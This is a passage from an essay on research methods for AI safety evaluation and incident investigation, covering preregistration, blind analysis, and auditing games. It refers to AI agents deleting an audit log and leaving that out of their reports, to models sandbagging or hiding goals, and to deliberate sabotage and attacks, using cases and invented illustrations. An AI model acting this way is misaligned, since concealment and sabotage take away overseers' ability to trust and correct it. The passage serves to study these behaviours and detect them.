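That made 62,808 runs, of which he analysed 60,112. For most items, a program compared the model's choice with an answer key. An LLM judge graded the refusal items after software removed signs of which model and scaffold produced each response.

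The plan also contained a rule for calling two conditions equivalent. A difference that is not statistically significant may still be real, because a small or noisy study can easily miss it. Gringras therefore had to name beforehand the largest difference he would ignore. He chose two percentage points, which he considered the smallest gap that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model. He could claim equivalence only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lay between −2 and +2 percentage points.

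| Scaffold, compared with direct answers | Change in safe answers (points) | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | −0.8 | −1.2 to −0.2 | Equivalent |
| Multi-agent | −0.8 | −1.5 to −0.2 | Equivalent |
| Map-reduce | −7.3 | −8.1 to −6.4 | Less safe |

The first two falls are statistically significant but still count as equivalent, because their intervals exclude zero and stay within the margin. With a margin of one point, both scaffolds would probably have failed. Someone who set the margin after seeing these intervals could therefore have decided whether the scaffolds passed.

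The multi-agent verdict is less reassuring than it looks because it rests on an average in which opposite changes mostly cancel. That scaffold lowered scores on BBQ by 7.6 points and raised them on TruthfulQA by 4.1. When Gringras applied the rule to each benchmark separately, only four of the 12 comparisons passed. In an early account of the study, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, he called the overall equivalence misleading. He fixed the margin beforehand, so he could not have chosen it to suit the results, but he applied it to an average that few users would care about.

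When a model splits up a multiple-choice question under map-reduce, it usually drops the answer options, so the copies working on the sub-questions don't receive them. Gringras put the options back for 200 items, which recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four models but none of it for Llama 4. Much of the fall on those items therefore seems to come from losing the options rather than from a weaker tendency to behave safely.

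This led him to ask how much question format matters in itself. He gave five models 220 items in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. Open-ended scores were about 5 points higher on BBQ, 6 on TruthfulQA and 20 on sycophancy, but 9 points lower on a test of general knowledge. An LLM judge graded the open-ended answers while a program scored the multiple-choice ones, so these gaps combine the effects of format and scoring method.

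### Why the choice of grader mattered

The registered grader for the refusal items was an LLM judge. An earlier draft of the paper used a keyword classifier, which looks for wording typical of refusals. The two methods agreed poorly over 11,622 responses, with a score of 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Gringras also compared the two methods on five exploratory findings about how models handle borderline requests. The keyword classifier would have created, reversed or overstated four of them. One reason is that models inside scaffolds give long explanations, and the classifier misclassifies long refusals as partial compliance. On one measure, which he calls sub-call leakage, the keyword method counted 160 cases in 407 and the LLM judge counted 18.

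A researcher could have used either method in good faith, since keyword classifiers are common, need little compute and are perfectly repeatable. Gringras used the wrong grader in a draft despite the registered plan. But the plan made the switch a departure he had to explain, and he went back to the judge he had registered.

A registered grader can still be inaccurate. The low agreement means that at least one method was often wrong, but it doesn't show which. In a check on 198 responses from the main study, a second model agreed with 90% of the original labels. Two models can make the same mistakes, though, and Gringras acknowledges that having people grade the answers blind would be a stronger check. It is best to check graders before freezing the analysis rules. Thomson, who is developing Prism, a tool that automates research on evaluations, used it to find a flaw in the scorers built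 into the Agentic Misalignment evaluation. A team that had frozen those scorers without checking them would have been committed to using them despite the flaw.

### When the plan proved wrong

Gringras's strict plan listed 29 analytic choices in advance, but he departed from it many times, and some of those departures were clearly right.

The most serious mistake was in the registered test of sycophancy. After early data collection, Gringras realised that its items tested factual knowledge about AI, such as whether the model uses a self-attention mechanism, and did not measure sycophancy or any other safety property. He registered an addendum with 500 new items, in which a user states an opinion and the model has to agree or disagree. He kept the 12,000 runs on the old items as a control, to see whether scaffolds disrupt a task unrelated to safety.

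Under the original plan, the paper would have falsely reported that scaffolding does not make models more sycophantic, because no scaffold significantly lowered any model's score on the old items. On the new items, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's resistance to sycophancy by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

This deviation is easy to defend because anyone can see the problem by reading the old items, without knowing any results, and because the paper reports both sets of results. The old items are less convincing in their new role, at least in the format experiment. The early account cited them as evidence that the open-ended judge was not simply lenient, since scores on them hardly changed between formats. But that experiment used only ten of the old items, and the interval for the difference runs from −16 to +15 points. The current paper no longer draws that conclusion.

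Another late change removed 2,000 sycophancy records labelled Gemini 3 Pro, because the provider had served Gemini 2.5 Pro instead. In the early account, all three scaffolds slightly reduced sycophancy on average, by 2.1 to 2.5 points, but after the exclusion only the multi-agent scaffold has a significant effect. The exclusion is still justified because the records came from the wrong model, regardless of how removing them changed the results. AISI's reason for leaving GPT-6 Astra out of its replay was harder to separate from the results, because it was based on what the model had said during the experiment.

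Replacing the registered statistical model with a simpler one was a weaker decision. Gringras did not fit a matched version of the original, so readers cannot compare the two. The log of deviations also needed correcting. An earlier version listed ReAct as running without tools and the critic as having two rounds of revision, but the current paper describes three tools and one round, as registered. A log written from memory can be wrong about what the code did, so it is worth generating as much of it as possible from the code.

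Some of the predictions also failed. Gringras expected scaffolds not to affect TruthfulQA scores, but map-reduce lowered them by 19 points. He also expected safety to decline steadily as scaffolds became more complex, but it barely changed until map-reduce, where it dropped. "Pre-registration kept me from quietly rearranging any of this after the fact," he wrote in *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*.

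### Frozen but still exploratory

Gringras designed the format experiment after the main study suggested that format mattered. He froze the design before running the experiment, and the early account described it as a separately preregistered confirmatory experiment with 18 pre-specified checks and no failures. The current paper describes it as exploratory and acknowledges that, for several of the checks, there is no independent, dated evidence that the criteria were set in advance.

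The new label is suitably modest because, without a public record, readers have to take the author's word for what he fixed and when. The experiment also reused the benchmarks that had suggested the idea, so it provides little evidence about whether format matters elsewhere. The 4,400 answers were new, which could justify a stronger label, but a gap of 20 points is just as large in an exploratory study.

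He was similarly strict about an experiment on prompts that tell a model to review its answer for bias. The registered protocol required items that were not in the main dataset, but all 600 turned out to be in it, and he did not run the registered tests. He therefore presents the results as only descriptive, even though the most forceful prompts lowered accuracy on BBQ for all six models, by 2 to 22 points.

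### What the rules could not fix

Gringras built the testing software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models under test, so small decisions about how to word prompts or extract answers may have suited that model. When he left Opus out, the map-reduce result held, but the small effects of the other two scaffolds were no longer significant. The main result therefore does not depend on Opus's data. Leaving Opus out cannot show whether the software inflates Opus's scores, because the other models' scores would be the same either way. Someone would have to repeat the study with software built using a different model to find out, as he recommends.

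Frozen rules also don't protect against bugs. In a side study of commercial scaffolds, the code that extracted answers sometimes read the pronoun "I" as a choice of option I. This error produced a 48-point gap between two products, which shrank to 15 points after a correction. Gringras found the bug by reading the raw answers next to their scores; a specification curve did not reveal it.

The BBQ result has also changed. The early account gave a gap of 16.2 points between formats, and the current paper gives 4.8. The open-ended score and the multiple-choice score on questions with a clear answer are the same in both, so the whole revision must come from the multiple-choice score on the 32 ambiguous questions, which must have risen from about 76% to 97%.

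The early account also concluded that the scaffold finding "was actually a format finding", because map-reduce made almost no difference in the format experiment once the format was held constant. But in that experiment every copy of the model received the full question, whereas in the main study each received only a sub-question, so the experiment left out the step under suspicion. Freezing a design preserves mistakes like this one, which someone reviewing the design beforehand might have caught.

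### Explore, freeze and test after an incident

Gringras could write his plan before he had any results. An incident investigator already knows the most striking result, so she cannot preregister the whole investigation, but she can leave some of the evidence unread until she has decided what to look for.

The following procedure is an illustration with invented numbers, not an established standard. It uses the earlier case of the agent that deleted an audit log during a nightly data job and did not mention this in its closing report. The company has 600 other transcripts of the same job. The investigator draws 150 at random to explore, and a colleague locks away the remaining 450. The investigator adds the incident transcript to the exploratory set and never counts it in a test.

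**Explore.** She reads the 150 transcripts however she likes, tries different measures and changes her mind. She notices that the agent seems to leave deletions out of its closing report more often when the deleted file was related to monitoring. It failed to mention the deletion in 13 of the 24 runs where it deleted a monitoring file, and in 30 of the 100 runs where it deleted only ordinary files. An ordinary significance test gives a p-value of about .03, but this is weak evidence because she found the pattern after trying many others.

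**Freeze.** She then writes down four things:

- The codebook lists which file paths count as monitoring files. A closing report mentions a deletion if it names the file or states that the agent removed files of that kind. A run with both kinds of deletion counts as a monitoring run, and only the monitoring file matters.
- The grader is one exact version of an LLM with one exact prompt. Before freezing it, she has two people code 100 exploratory reports by hand and checks that its errors are about equally common for both kinds of file.
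- The decision rule has three outcomes. The data support her hypothesis if the omission rate is at least 15 points higher for monitoring files and the 95% interval excludes zero. They count against a gap that large if the whole interval lies below 15 points. Anything else is inconclusive.
- If the sealed transcripts are inconclusive, she will run the job 400 more times and apply the same rule to those runs alone.

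She gives the plan a date that others can verify. If the plan is confidential, she can publish a hash of the file and release the plan later. A hash is a short code computed from the file that would change if anyone altered the text.

**Test.** Her colleague unlocks the 450 transcripts and she runs the frozen analysis once. The result is inconclusive, so she goes on to the reruns. In each rerun, the agent has to clear space on a disk. The largest file is an audit log in half of the reruns and a cache of the same size in the other half. Suppose the agent deletes the largest file every time.

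| Data | Monitoring file: not mentioned | Ordinary file: not mentioned | Gap (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory transcripts | 13 of 24 (54%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 24 | Not used |
| Sealed transcripts | 28 of 70 (40%) | 93 of 300 (31%) | 9 | −4 to 22 |
| Fresh reruns | 66 of 200 (33%) | 62 of 200 (31%) | 2 | −7 to 11 |

The reruns count against the hypothesis. The agent leaves out about a third of its deletions whatever the file is, so the missing line in the incident report is weak evidence that it was hiding the audit log in particular. If she had stopped after the first row, she would have reported, with a p-value, that the agent conceals what it does to monitoring.

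The test was fair. If the true gap had been 24 points, the sealed transcripts alone would have supported her hypothesis about 92% of the time. If there had been no gap, the two stages together would have wrongly supported it less than 1% of the time. She could calculate both figures before unlocking the transcripts, and if the first had been low, she would have needed more transcripts or a different question.

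The reruns also isolate the effect of the monitoring file on the agent's reports, because only the file differs. The sealed transcripts cannot isolate this effect because, in ordinary runs, monitoring files may turn up mainly in long, complicated jobs, where the agent's reports are sloppier anyway.

If the plan proves wrong halfway through, the investigator can handle this as Gringras handled his better deviations. For example, if she discovers that 40 of the sealed runs came from an older version of the agent, she can drop them, provided she would have done so whatever they contained, and report the result with and without them. But if she notices a more interesting pattern in the sealed transcripts, that would be a new exploratory finding.

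### Urgent cases

One objection is that an incident is an emergency. A company cannot leave 450 transcripts unread when one of them may show an attack on another customer, and should not keep a dangerous agent running while someone refines a codebook.

Decisions to switch off an agent, revoke its credentials or warn a victim can rest on weak evidence, because waiting may be much worse than a false alarm. They don't depend on knowing whether the agent meant to conceal something. A separate team can search every transcript for harm straight away, as long as it tells the investigator only what she needs to act on. She will sometimes learn about a transcript anyway, since a second serious attack would be hard to keep from her. She should then move that transcript to the exploratory set and report that she did.

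Speed matters more for disclosure, but a company can publish what happened before it explains why. In July, Anthropic could have described its models' actions just as quickly and labelled its view of what the models believed as exploratory. Checking a grader and running a test take longer, but those results can follow later.

### Unique cases

Another objection is that every incident is different, so investigators have nothing to test a hypothesis on. This is true for some questions, such as whether the agent deleted the log, when, and with whose credentials. These are facts about a single run, and the investigator should settle them from the records.

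Explanations usually claim more than that. If an investigator writes that a model conceals its actions, or reasons selectively in favour of finishing its task, she is describing a tendency, which should show up in other runs. AISI did roughly this when it used 100 new scenarios to move from one attack to a general hypothesis. If the investigator insists that her explanation applies only to this run, no further data can count against it, so readers should give it little weight.

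Even a good test of a tendency leaves some doubt about the original run. An agent that usually omits deletions out of habit might have had another reason in that run. Restarting the agent from a point shortly before the deletion brings the test closer to the incident, because the agent then has the same history.

If there are too few comparable transcripts to divide, for example only ten, it is better to explore all of them and test on reruns. Splitting one long transcript in half is a poor substitute because what the agent wrote in the first half influences what it does in the second.

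### When nobody can rerun the model

Reruns are not always possible. The outside investigators at OpenAI could not query the main model in the attack on Hugging Face. Hundreds of agents took part, and one agent's messages shaped what the next one did, so restarting a single agent would recreate little of the attack. Nobody should repeat an attack on a real company's systems, and a model may notice that a simulated copy is not real.

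Transcripts that nobody has read are then the only test available, so investigators need to set some aside on the first day. If they have already read everything, they can still report every measure they tried and state what future evidence would change their minds, but their explanation remains exploratory.

Developers can make this situation less common by keeping the exact model, tools and settings from any run that causes harm. The mislabelled Gemini records show why recording only the model's name is not enough.

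## Re-analysis by people who do not know the outcome

An investigator who freezes her rules before opening the sealed transcripts cannot change the rules to fit what the transcripts contain, but she wrote them knowing how the incident ended. In a blind re-analysis, she gives part of the work to other people and hides the outcome, the experimental condition or her own conclusion from them. People often confuse this with an independent analysis of the same data or a replication on new data.

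| Check | Errors it can remove | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Independent analyst, same data | Coding slips and one team's peculiar choices | Bias from knowing the outcome; chance patterns in the data |
| Blind analyst, same data | Steering towards an expected answer | Bugs, poor measures and chance patterns |
| Replication on new data | Patterns that chance or selection put into the first dataset | A poor measure, used again; steering by a team that knows what to expect |

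An independent re-analysis can be very useful even when the analyst already knows the original result. Silberzahn and Uhlmann (2015) describe an example in *Many hands make tight work*. They had published evidence that noble-sounding German surnames, such as König (king), help people's careers. Uri Simonsohn, one of the psychologists behind the simulations of false positives, asked for their data. Rerunning their original analysis reproduced the result, but his own method, which they conceded was better, showed no link between such surnames and jobs in management. Simonsohn already knew their result and doubted it. Sceptics can bias an analysis too, so it matters that the original team could examine his method and agree with it.

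A company could instead ask its own staff to rate transcripts without telling them which ones came from an incident. The staff would not be independent, though, and might share the company's blind spots. When AISI and Anthropic investigated Mythos 5's attack, they were partly independent, but both knew how it had ended. New data would not have removed every source of bias either, because a leading question also distorts the answers in fresh runs.

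### Hiding the answer in physics

Klein and Roodman report in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics* that four measurements of the speed of light from the 1930s were all off by about 17 kilometres per second in the same direction. A later review of the experiments suggested that investigators search for errors until their result is close to the accepted value, and then stop. Klein and Roodman caution that nobody can prove what the experimenters were thinking, and that shared techniques could also make results cluster.

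They also calculate how slightly a team needs to tune its analysis to produce a false discovery. Suppose 2,500 background events fall where physicists are looking for a new particle, and there is no particle. The team applies ten selection rules that should each keep 90% of the events, leaving about 872. If the team tunes each rule to keep 1% more events than it should, about 91 extra events survive. The standard deviation is about 30 events, so the excess is about three standard deviations, which chance alone would produce less than once in 700 tries.

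One defence is a hidden offset. The KTeV experiment used it to measure a slight difference between matter and antimatter in the decay of particles called kaons. Two earlier experiments had disagreed about the size of the difference, so the physicists could easily have favoured one of the published answers. They worked as follows:

1. A random-number generator chose a secret constant and a secret sign, plus or minus.
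2. The analysis program multiplied the true result by the sign, added the constant and displayed only the total.
3. The physicists chose which events to keep, corrected for the detector's flaws and compared the data with simulations.
4. When they had finished, they removed the disguise.

Suppose the true result is 20, the sign is minus and the constant is 47, so the screen shows 27. A correction then raises the true result to 22, and the screen shows 25. The physicists can tell that the correction changed the result by two units, but not whether it moved the result towards the answer they expected. In practice, KTeV had to reveal the sign early to finish estimating its uncertainties, and it revealed the constant only a week before announcing the result.

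An offset was not enough for BABAR, an experiment that compared the decays of particles called B mesons with those of their antimatter counterparts. The answer was visible in a plot the team needed to check its work. The team therefore flipped the plot for one type of particle and shifted both plots to hide the difference. In later rounds, it combined the two types in one plot.

MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015), a psychologist and a physicist, urged other fields to adopt blind analysis. Stanford News (2015) describes their options as adding random noise, adding a systematic bias or scrambling labels. In PsyPost's *Blind analysis could reduce bias in social science biology research*, Perlmutter describes a low-tech version in which a colleague randomises the group labels.

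Shuffling the labels would suit the red-team test in which an agent's notes described a script as either an oversight monitor or a disk-usage check. Most of the 90 refusals came under the oversight notes, so dropping them created an apparent effect. If a colleague shuffled the labels across all 400 runs, the analyst would see about 45 refusals in each group and would have to decide how to treat them without knowing which rule favoured her hypothesis. Renaming the groups A and B would be weaker, because she could still see that dropping the refusals created a difference between the groups, and might drop them for that reason.

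Blinding can make investigators miss a real signal. Klein and Roodman quote a physicist who was searching for a rare decay and concentrated on reducing the background. When he heard that another laboratory had seen the decay, he looked again and found a signal he could have seen "on the first day". Investigators can reduce this risk by leaving some of the data open for exploration. Blinding also addresses only the experimenter's own bias, so a blind result can still be wrong. Klein and Roodman accept correcting a known mistake after unblinding, as long as the paper explains which choices were made after that point.

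### A secret signal in the data

Besides hiding the answer to help prevent false discoveries, researchers can plant a fake one to test whether a team would recognise a real discovery. LIGO, which runs gravitational-wave detectors in the United States, and Virgo, its partner in Italy, did this with data from a run that ended in October 2010. A few members had permission to add fake signals to the data. They could add none, one or several, and recorded what they had done in a sealed envelope.

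On September 16, 2010, the detectors picked up a strong signal, which the scientists nicknamed the Big Dog. They alerted telescopes, looked for faults in the equipment and estimated that noise would produce such a coincidence about once in 7,000 years. They wrote a paper announcing the first direct detection of gravitational waves, and voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough. On March 14, 2011, they opened the envelope in front of about 300 colleagues and learned that the signal was fake.

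The details in the envelope didn't match the paper. The scientists had concluded that two black holes had merged in the direction of the constellation Canis Major, but the envelope described a neutron star and a black hole somewhere else. Within hours, they traced the discrepancy to the team that had planted the signal using old software with an outdated model and a sign error. The scientists had described the data correctly, and the details in the envelope were wrong. If they had known those details beforehand, they might have adjusted their analysis to agree with them.

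Planting one signal is a weak test of how often a search succeeds, because a team that catches half of all signals has an even chance of catching that one. A test of Anthropic's transcript scan would need more planted incidents. If colleagues planted 20 and the scan found them all, that would be good evidence that its true detection rate is above about 86%, because a scan with a lower rate would find all 20 less than 5% of the time.

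### What a fingerprint examiner sees first

Klein and Roodman warn that their methods, and perhaps all blind methods, fail when people pick out events by inspecting them one at a time. Reading transcripts is this kind of work, and a program can't hide a reader's impression by adding a constant to it, as it can with a number. Forensic examiners have the same difficulty, and they address it by controlling what the examiner knows.

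Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, tested five fingerprint experts with an average of 17 years of experience. They took one pair of prints per expert from the archives, which that expert had judged a definite match in a real case in 2000. Two other experienced examiners, who knew nothing about the cases or the study, confirmed that all five pairs matched.

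A colleague then gave each expert the old pair and described it as the one the FBI had wrongly matched in its hunt for the Madrid train bomber. The experts had agreed months earlier to be tested but did not know when, so they thought this was ordinary work. The colleague told them to ignore the background and judge only the prints. Three now called their pair a definite non-match, one found too little information to decide, and only one still saw a match.

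With five experts, the true share who would change their minds could be anywhere from about 28% to over 99%. Dror and colleagues also had no comparison group that re-examined old prints without the misleading story, so ordinary inconsistency may account for some of the changes. The story was also unusually strong. But the experts had previously called these prints definite matches, and most changed their minds despite being told to ignore the context.

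Even relevant evidence can distort a judgement if people see it too early. In *Cognitive and Contextual Influences in Determination of Latent Fingerprint Suitability*, Fraser-Mackenzie, Dror and Wertheim asked examiners whether prints from crime scenes were good enough to compare with other prints. Examiners were more likely to say yes when they could see a non-matching print beside the one they were judging, even if the one they were judging was of very poor quality.

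Sequential unmasking is a response to these problems. A case manager first gives the examiner only the print from the crime scene, and the examiner records its features and whether it is usable. The examiner then receives the suspect's print and compares the two. The examiner sees other information, such as a confession or a colleague's verdict, last or not at all. The examiner may revise an earlier judgement but must keep the original on file and explain the change.

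A transcript reader could work in the same order. She would first read the agent's actions and the replies, and record how suspicious they looked. She would then read the chain of thought and record a second judgement before learning the outcome. The difference between the two judgements would show how much the chain of thought had swayed her. For some readers it could be very large, as it was for Anthropic's monitor.

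### Many teams and one dataset

Independent analysts may disagree even if none of them is trying to reach a particular result. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same records of 2,053 footballers and asked whether referees were more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect in that direction and nine did not. The teams' estimates of the odds ratio, which is 1 if skin tone makes no difference, ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31.

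The range makes the disagreement look larger than it was. Of the 29 estimates, 26 fell between 0.89 and 1.48, and the highest had a confidence interval from 0.11 to nearly 79. But someone who read only one of these analyses would have had roughly a one-in-three chance of seeing no significant effect reported. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables, and neither their expertise nor their prior beliefs readily explained the differences in results.

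Teams also reviewed each other's methods with the results removed, and could then change their own. They still reached different answers after this blind review, and the reviewers' ratings did not explain the differences between their answers. After the results came out, one team leader noticed that some non-significant findings might come from controlling for a player's league and club. The dataset recorded league and club at only one point in time, but counted red cards over whole careers. The organisers asked the ten affected teams to rerun their models without these variables and let them choose which version to report. There was a good reason for the change, but the teams chose knowing how it would affect their results.

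The second study, *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020), had 70 teams test nine hypotheses on brain scans of 108 people. The organisers fixed the hypotheses in advance, and no two teams analysed the scans in the same way. The share of teams reporting a significant result was 84% for one hypothesis, about 6% for three others, and between 21% and 37% for the remaining five. For a hypothesis at 37%, two teams picked at random would contradict each other about 47% of the time.

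Much of this disagreement came late in the analysis. Many teams had similar maps of brain activity but drew different conclusions after choosing their own thresholds and boundaries for brain regions. When the organisers pooled the maps, they found significant agreement about which areas were active. In an incident investigation, two teams might agree on what a model did at each step but disagree on whether to call it deception. They should therefore publish how they coded each action as well as their verdicts.

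Some of the variation was error. Four imaging teams used a model that failed to separate two effects, and their maps were nearly opposite to everyone else's. *One data set, many analysts* (Kummerfeld and Jones, 2023) identifies three pitfalls behind the variation in such studies and suggests how to avoid them. An independent analyst can help catch these errors. But 70 careful teams could all be blind to the outcome, or all preregister their plans, and still choose 70 different defensible analyses, so one re-analysis cannot show how much the answer depends on such choices.

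### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group builds a flaw into a model and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic asked research teams to investigate a model with a hidden goal. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that Anthropic later gave the same challenge to an AI agent, which found the goal. Because the organisers know the answer, they can measure how often investigators are wrong, which is impossible in most real incidents.

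To measure false accusations as well, a game needs innocent models. The earlier game had none, but *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included three. A red team at AISI and its partners trained these three to have distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives, and trained two others to sandbag, which means hiding an ability during a test. A blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging, using transcripts, prompts and tools that read a model's internal activations.

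The blue team classified one of the five models correctly. It missed one sandbagger and accused all three harmless models of sandbagging. After another 80 person-hours, during which it could also train the models, it got two right. Calling every model harmless would have got three right. The distracting habits had made the harmless models' transcripts look suspicious to skilled people who expected to find sandbagging.

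Afterwards, the two teams shared the answers and tried further techniques, several of which looked promising. Taylor and colleagues warn that these results are not strong evidence that the blue team could have won with those techniques. Someone who knows the answer can keep adjusting a method until it gives that answer. With only one blue team, the game is too small to give reliable error rates, and the red team had trained the models specifically to defeat detection.

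Blind auditors did much better against models that did not hide their sabotage. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two benign ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts, and Bowman had two hours to identify the saboteurs. He classified all five models correctly, which had a 1 in 32 chance of happening by coin toss. Bowman did not know the labels, but he was not independent, since he works for Anthropic and co-authored the report.

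The automated agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs in its own summary. It nearly always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts, but lost that evidence when it averaged thousands of scores. Bowman found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts himself. Investigators who rely on an AI summary of a large set of transcripts could miss the decisive cases in the same way.

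*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, with 56 models that each had one of 14 hidden behaviours. An AI investigator found the behaviour about 37% of the time with basic tools and more than half the time with the best ones. The scoring was generous, because the investigator could name up to ten candidates per model and succeeded if any was right. Since every model had a hidden behaviour, the test also could not measure how often the investigator would report one in a model that had none. Even if the investigator with basic tools never raised a false alarm, a clean result from it would multiply the odds of a hidden behaviour only by 0.63, which is weak evidence that a model has none.

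An auditor's instructions can also undo some of the blinding. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) told an AI auditor that the model was hiding a secret word, so the auditor only had to work out which word. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) let its auditor answer that there was no hidden behaviour, but also told it to commit to the most likely one "even if the evidence is weak". These instructions may suit a contest to identify hidden behaviours, but in an incident investigation they would lead auditors to blame harmless models.

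### Reading the deleted-log case blind

This example uses invented numbers and returns to the agent that deleted an audit log. The investigator now suspects that the agent was planning to avoid oversight before the deletion, and she has quoted several earlier lines from its chain of thought as evidence. She wants to know whether those lines would look suspicious to someone who did not know about the deletion.

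Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair* notes that blinding takes at least two parties, one to disguise the data and one to plan the analysis. The investigator therefore asks a colleague to prepare the transcripts.

1. **Choose.** The colleague takes 20 runs in which the agent deleted an audit log, including the original incident, and 40 in which it deleted only ordinary files. He matches them on the job, the version of the agent and how full the disk was. He does not match them on remarks about monitoring, because that would erase the difference she is looking for.
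2. **Cut.** He ends every transcript just before the agent's first deletion of any file. If he cut only the incident runs at a dramatic moment, the readers would soon learn to recognise them.
3. **Mask.** He replaces the names of the company, the model and the servers, and removes dates. He leaves in the fact that a file is an audit log, since this is relevant to the agent's intent.
4. **Plant.** He adds five transcripts that he has edited so that the agent clearly states a plan to avoid oversight.
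5. **Rate.** One group of readers sees the cut transcripts in random order and rates from 0 to 10 how strongly each suggests such a plan. A separate group rates the complete versions.

| Transcripts | Number | Average rating, ending hidden | Average rating, ending shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent deleted an audit log | 20 | 3.4 | 6.8 |
| Agent deleted only ordinary files | 40 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Planted statement of intent | 5 | 8.2 | 8.9 |

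Readers who could not see the ending rated the incident runs only 0.3 points more suspicious than the ordinary ones. If ratings typically vary by about two points between transcripts, the 95% interval for that gap is roughly −0.8 to 1.4. A small difference is possible, but the high ratings for the planted transcripts show that readers could recognise a plan when the agent stated one. The investigator should therefore stop treating the earlier lines as evidence of a plan, which leaves her case dependent on the deletion and whatever followed it.

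Some of the jump from 3.4 to 6.8 is justified, because deleting an audit log is some evidence of intent. To isolate the bias, she could ask both groups whether a single early remark, such as "tidy up before the morning check", refers to avoiding an audit. If readers who know the ending say yes more often, she should not count their answers as evidence in addition to the deletion. The colleague could also attach an invented deletion to some ordinary transcripts, much as the anaesthetists' study used invented injuries.

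If there is only one incident transcript, the colleague can hide it among 19 matched ordinary ones. If nothing before the harmful act sets it apart, it has a one-in-20 chance of receiving the highest average rating. Even a single incident can therefore be tested simply at the usual 5% level, though the second- or third-highest rating would be weak evidence either way.

### When readers can guess the ending

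Masking works poorly for famous incidents. Anyone who follows AI safety would recognise a model that uses fake accounts to defend its malicious code, even if the transcript's names were changed. After each transcript, readers should say whether they recognised the case, so that the investigator can report the ratings of those who did separately. Asking them to guess the ending is less informative, because a correct guess could mean either that the masking had failed or that the agent's intentions were visible in the transcript.

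Long transcripts also reveal their endings gradually. Mythos 5 took more than a thousand actions between committing to upload its malicious package and uploading it. Cutting the transcript just before the upload would leave in all the actions that point towards it, but cutting it before the commitment would hide most of the behaviour that the readers need to judge. The colleague could give different readers versions with different cuts, as long as the investigator chooses the cuts beforehand and reports them all.

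Suitable readers are also scarce, because few people can follow a long cyberattack and those who can have probably heard about the famous ones. The blue team in the sandbagging game spent an average of 48 person-hours on each model and still did badly. Narrower questions need less expertise. In the football study, two people who did not know the research question rated players' skin tone from photographs, and their ratings agreed closely (a correlation of 0.92). Checking whether a closing report mentions a deleted file is a similarly narrow task, but judging whether the agent was deceptive takes more expertise.

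AI graders are cheaper, but a grader trained after an incident may have accounts of it in its training data, and Anthropic has published the full Mythos 5 transcript. The safest choice is a model whose training data ended before the incident. An investigator using a newer model can show it the masked opening and ask it to predict what happens next. If the prediction includes details that aren't in the opening, such as the real name of the package, the model was probably trained on accounts of the case. The absence of such details doesn't rule this out, and that training could still affect the model's ratings.

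MacCoun and Perlmutter expect motivation to be an obstacle too, because blinding makes it harder for investigators to reach the result they would like. They argue that researchers should test how well different blinding methods work instead of assuming that they work. Researchers could do this for AI with auditing games. The organisers could give several teams the same harmless model, tell half of them that it had caused an incident, and count how many teams in each half report that it is harmful.

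## How common these practices are in AI safety research

Gringras calls preregistration "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation" but gives no count to support the claim. He may well be right. Published counts mostly cover related practices, such as reporting uncertainty or checking LLM graders against human graders, and only some of those counts include safety papers.

### What researchers have counted

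The closest thing to a count is in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026). Navaie registered a plan to code at least 30 randomly chosen alignment papers for five practices, but has so far published only a pilot of ten papers, coded without a second coder. None of the ten cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its main claim. One met the standard for transparency, one met the standard for complete reporting, and nine discussed their limitations in some depth.

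With only ten papers, the true share citing independent verification could be as high as 28%. The measure also undercounts verification of new work, because a paper cannot cite a replication that comes out after it. Palisade's first report on shutdown resistance would probably have scored zero, although Google DeepMind re-analysed the behaviour at about the same time.

Navaie also scored eight influential papers from 2017 to 2023 on eight principles, from 0 (absent) to 2 (met). All eight papers scored zero on complete reporting, which includes publishing failures alongside successes and specifying the main outcomes beforehand. This is the figure closest to Gringras's claim, but the principle also covers funding disclosures and record-keeping, so a zero can't be attributed to a missing plan alone. Navaie chose the papers for breadth rather than at random, and a second coder scored only three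 of them.

Navaie writes in this audit that independent verification scored near zero in every group of papers, but its score in the table is 0.75 or 1 in three of the four groups. The two principles that scored zero in all four groups were complete reporting and structured accounting for uncertainty.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger review that covers language model benchmarks in general. Its 29 expert reviewers examined the 445 papers that introduced a suitable benchmark, out of 46,114 conference papers published between 2018 and 2024. Only 16% of the 445 used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About 8% of the benchmarks concerned alignment, so the 16% figure mostly describes other work.

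Two reviewers independently coded 46 of these papers. Their agreement, averaged over 30 questions, was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a yes/no question, that would mean they disagreed about roughly one paper in four. They may have agreed more on this question, since an error bar is easier to spot than a contested definition. Still, the 16% is better read as "a small minority" than as an exact figure.

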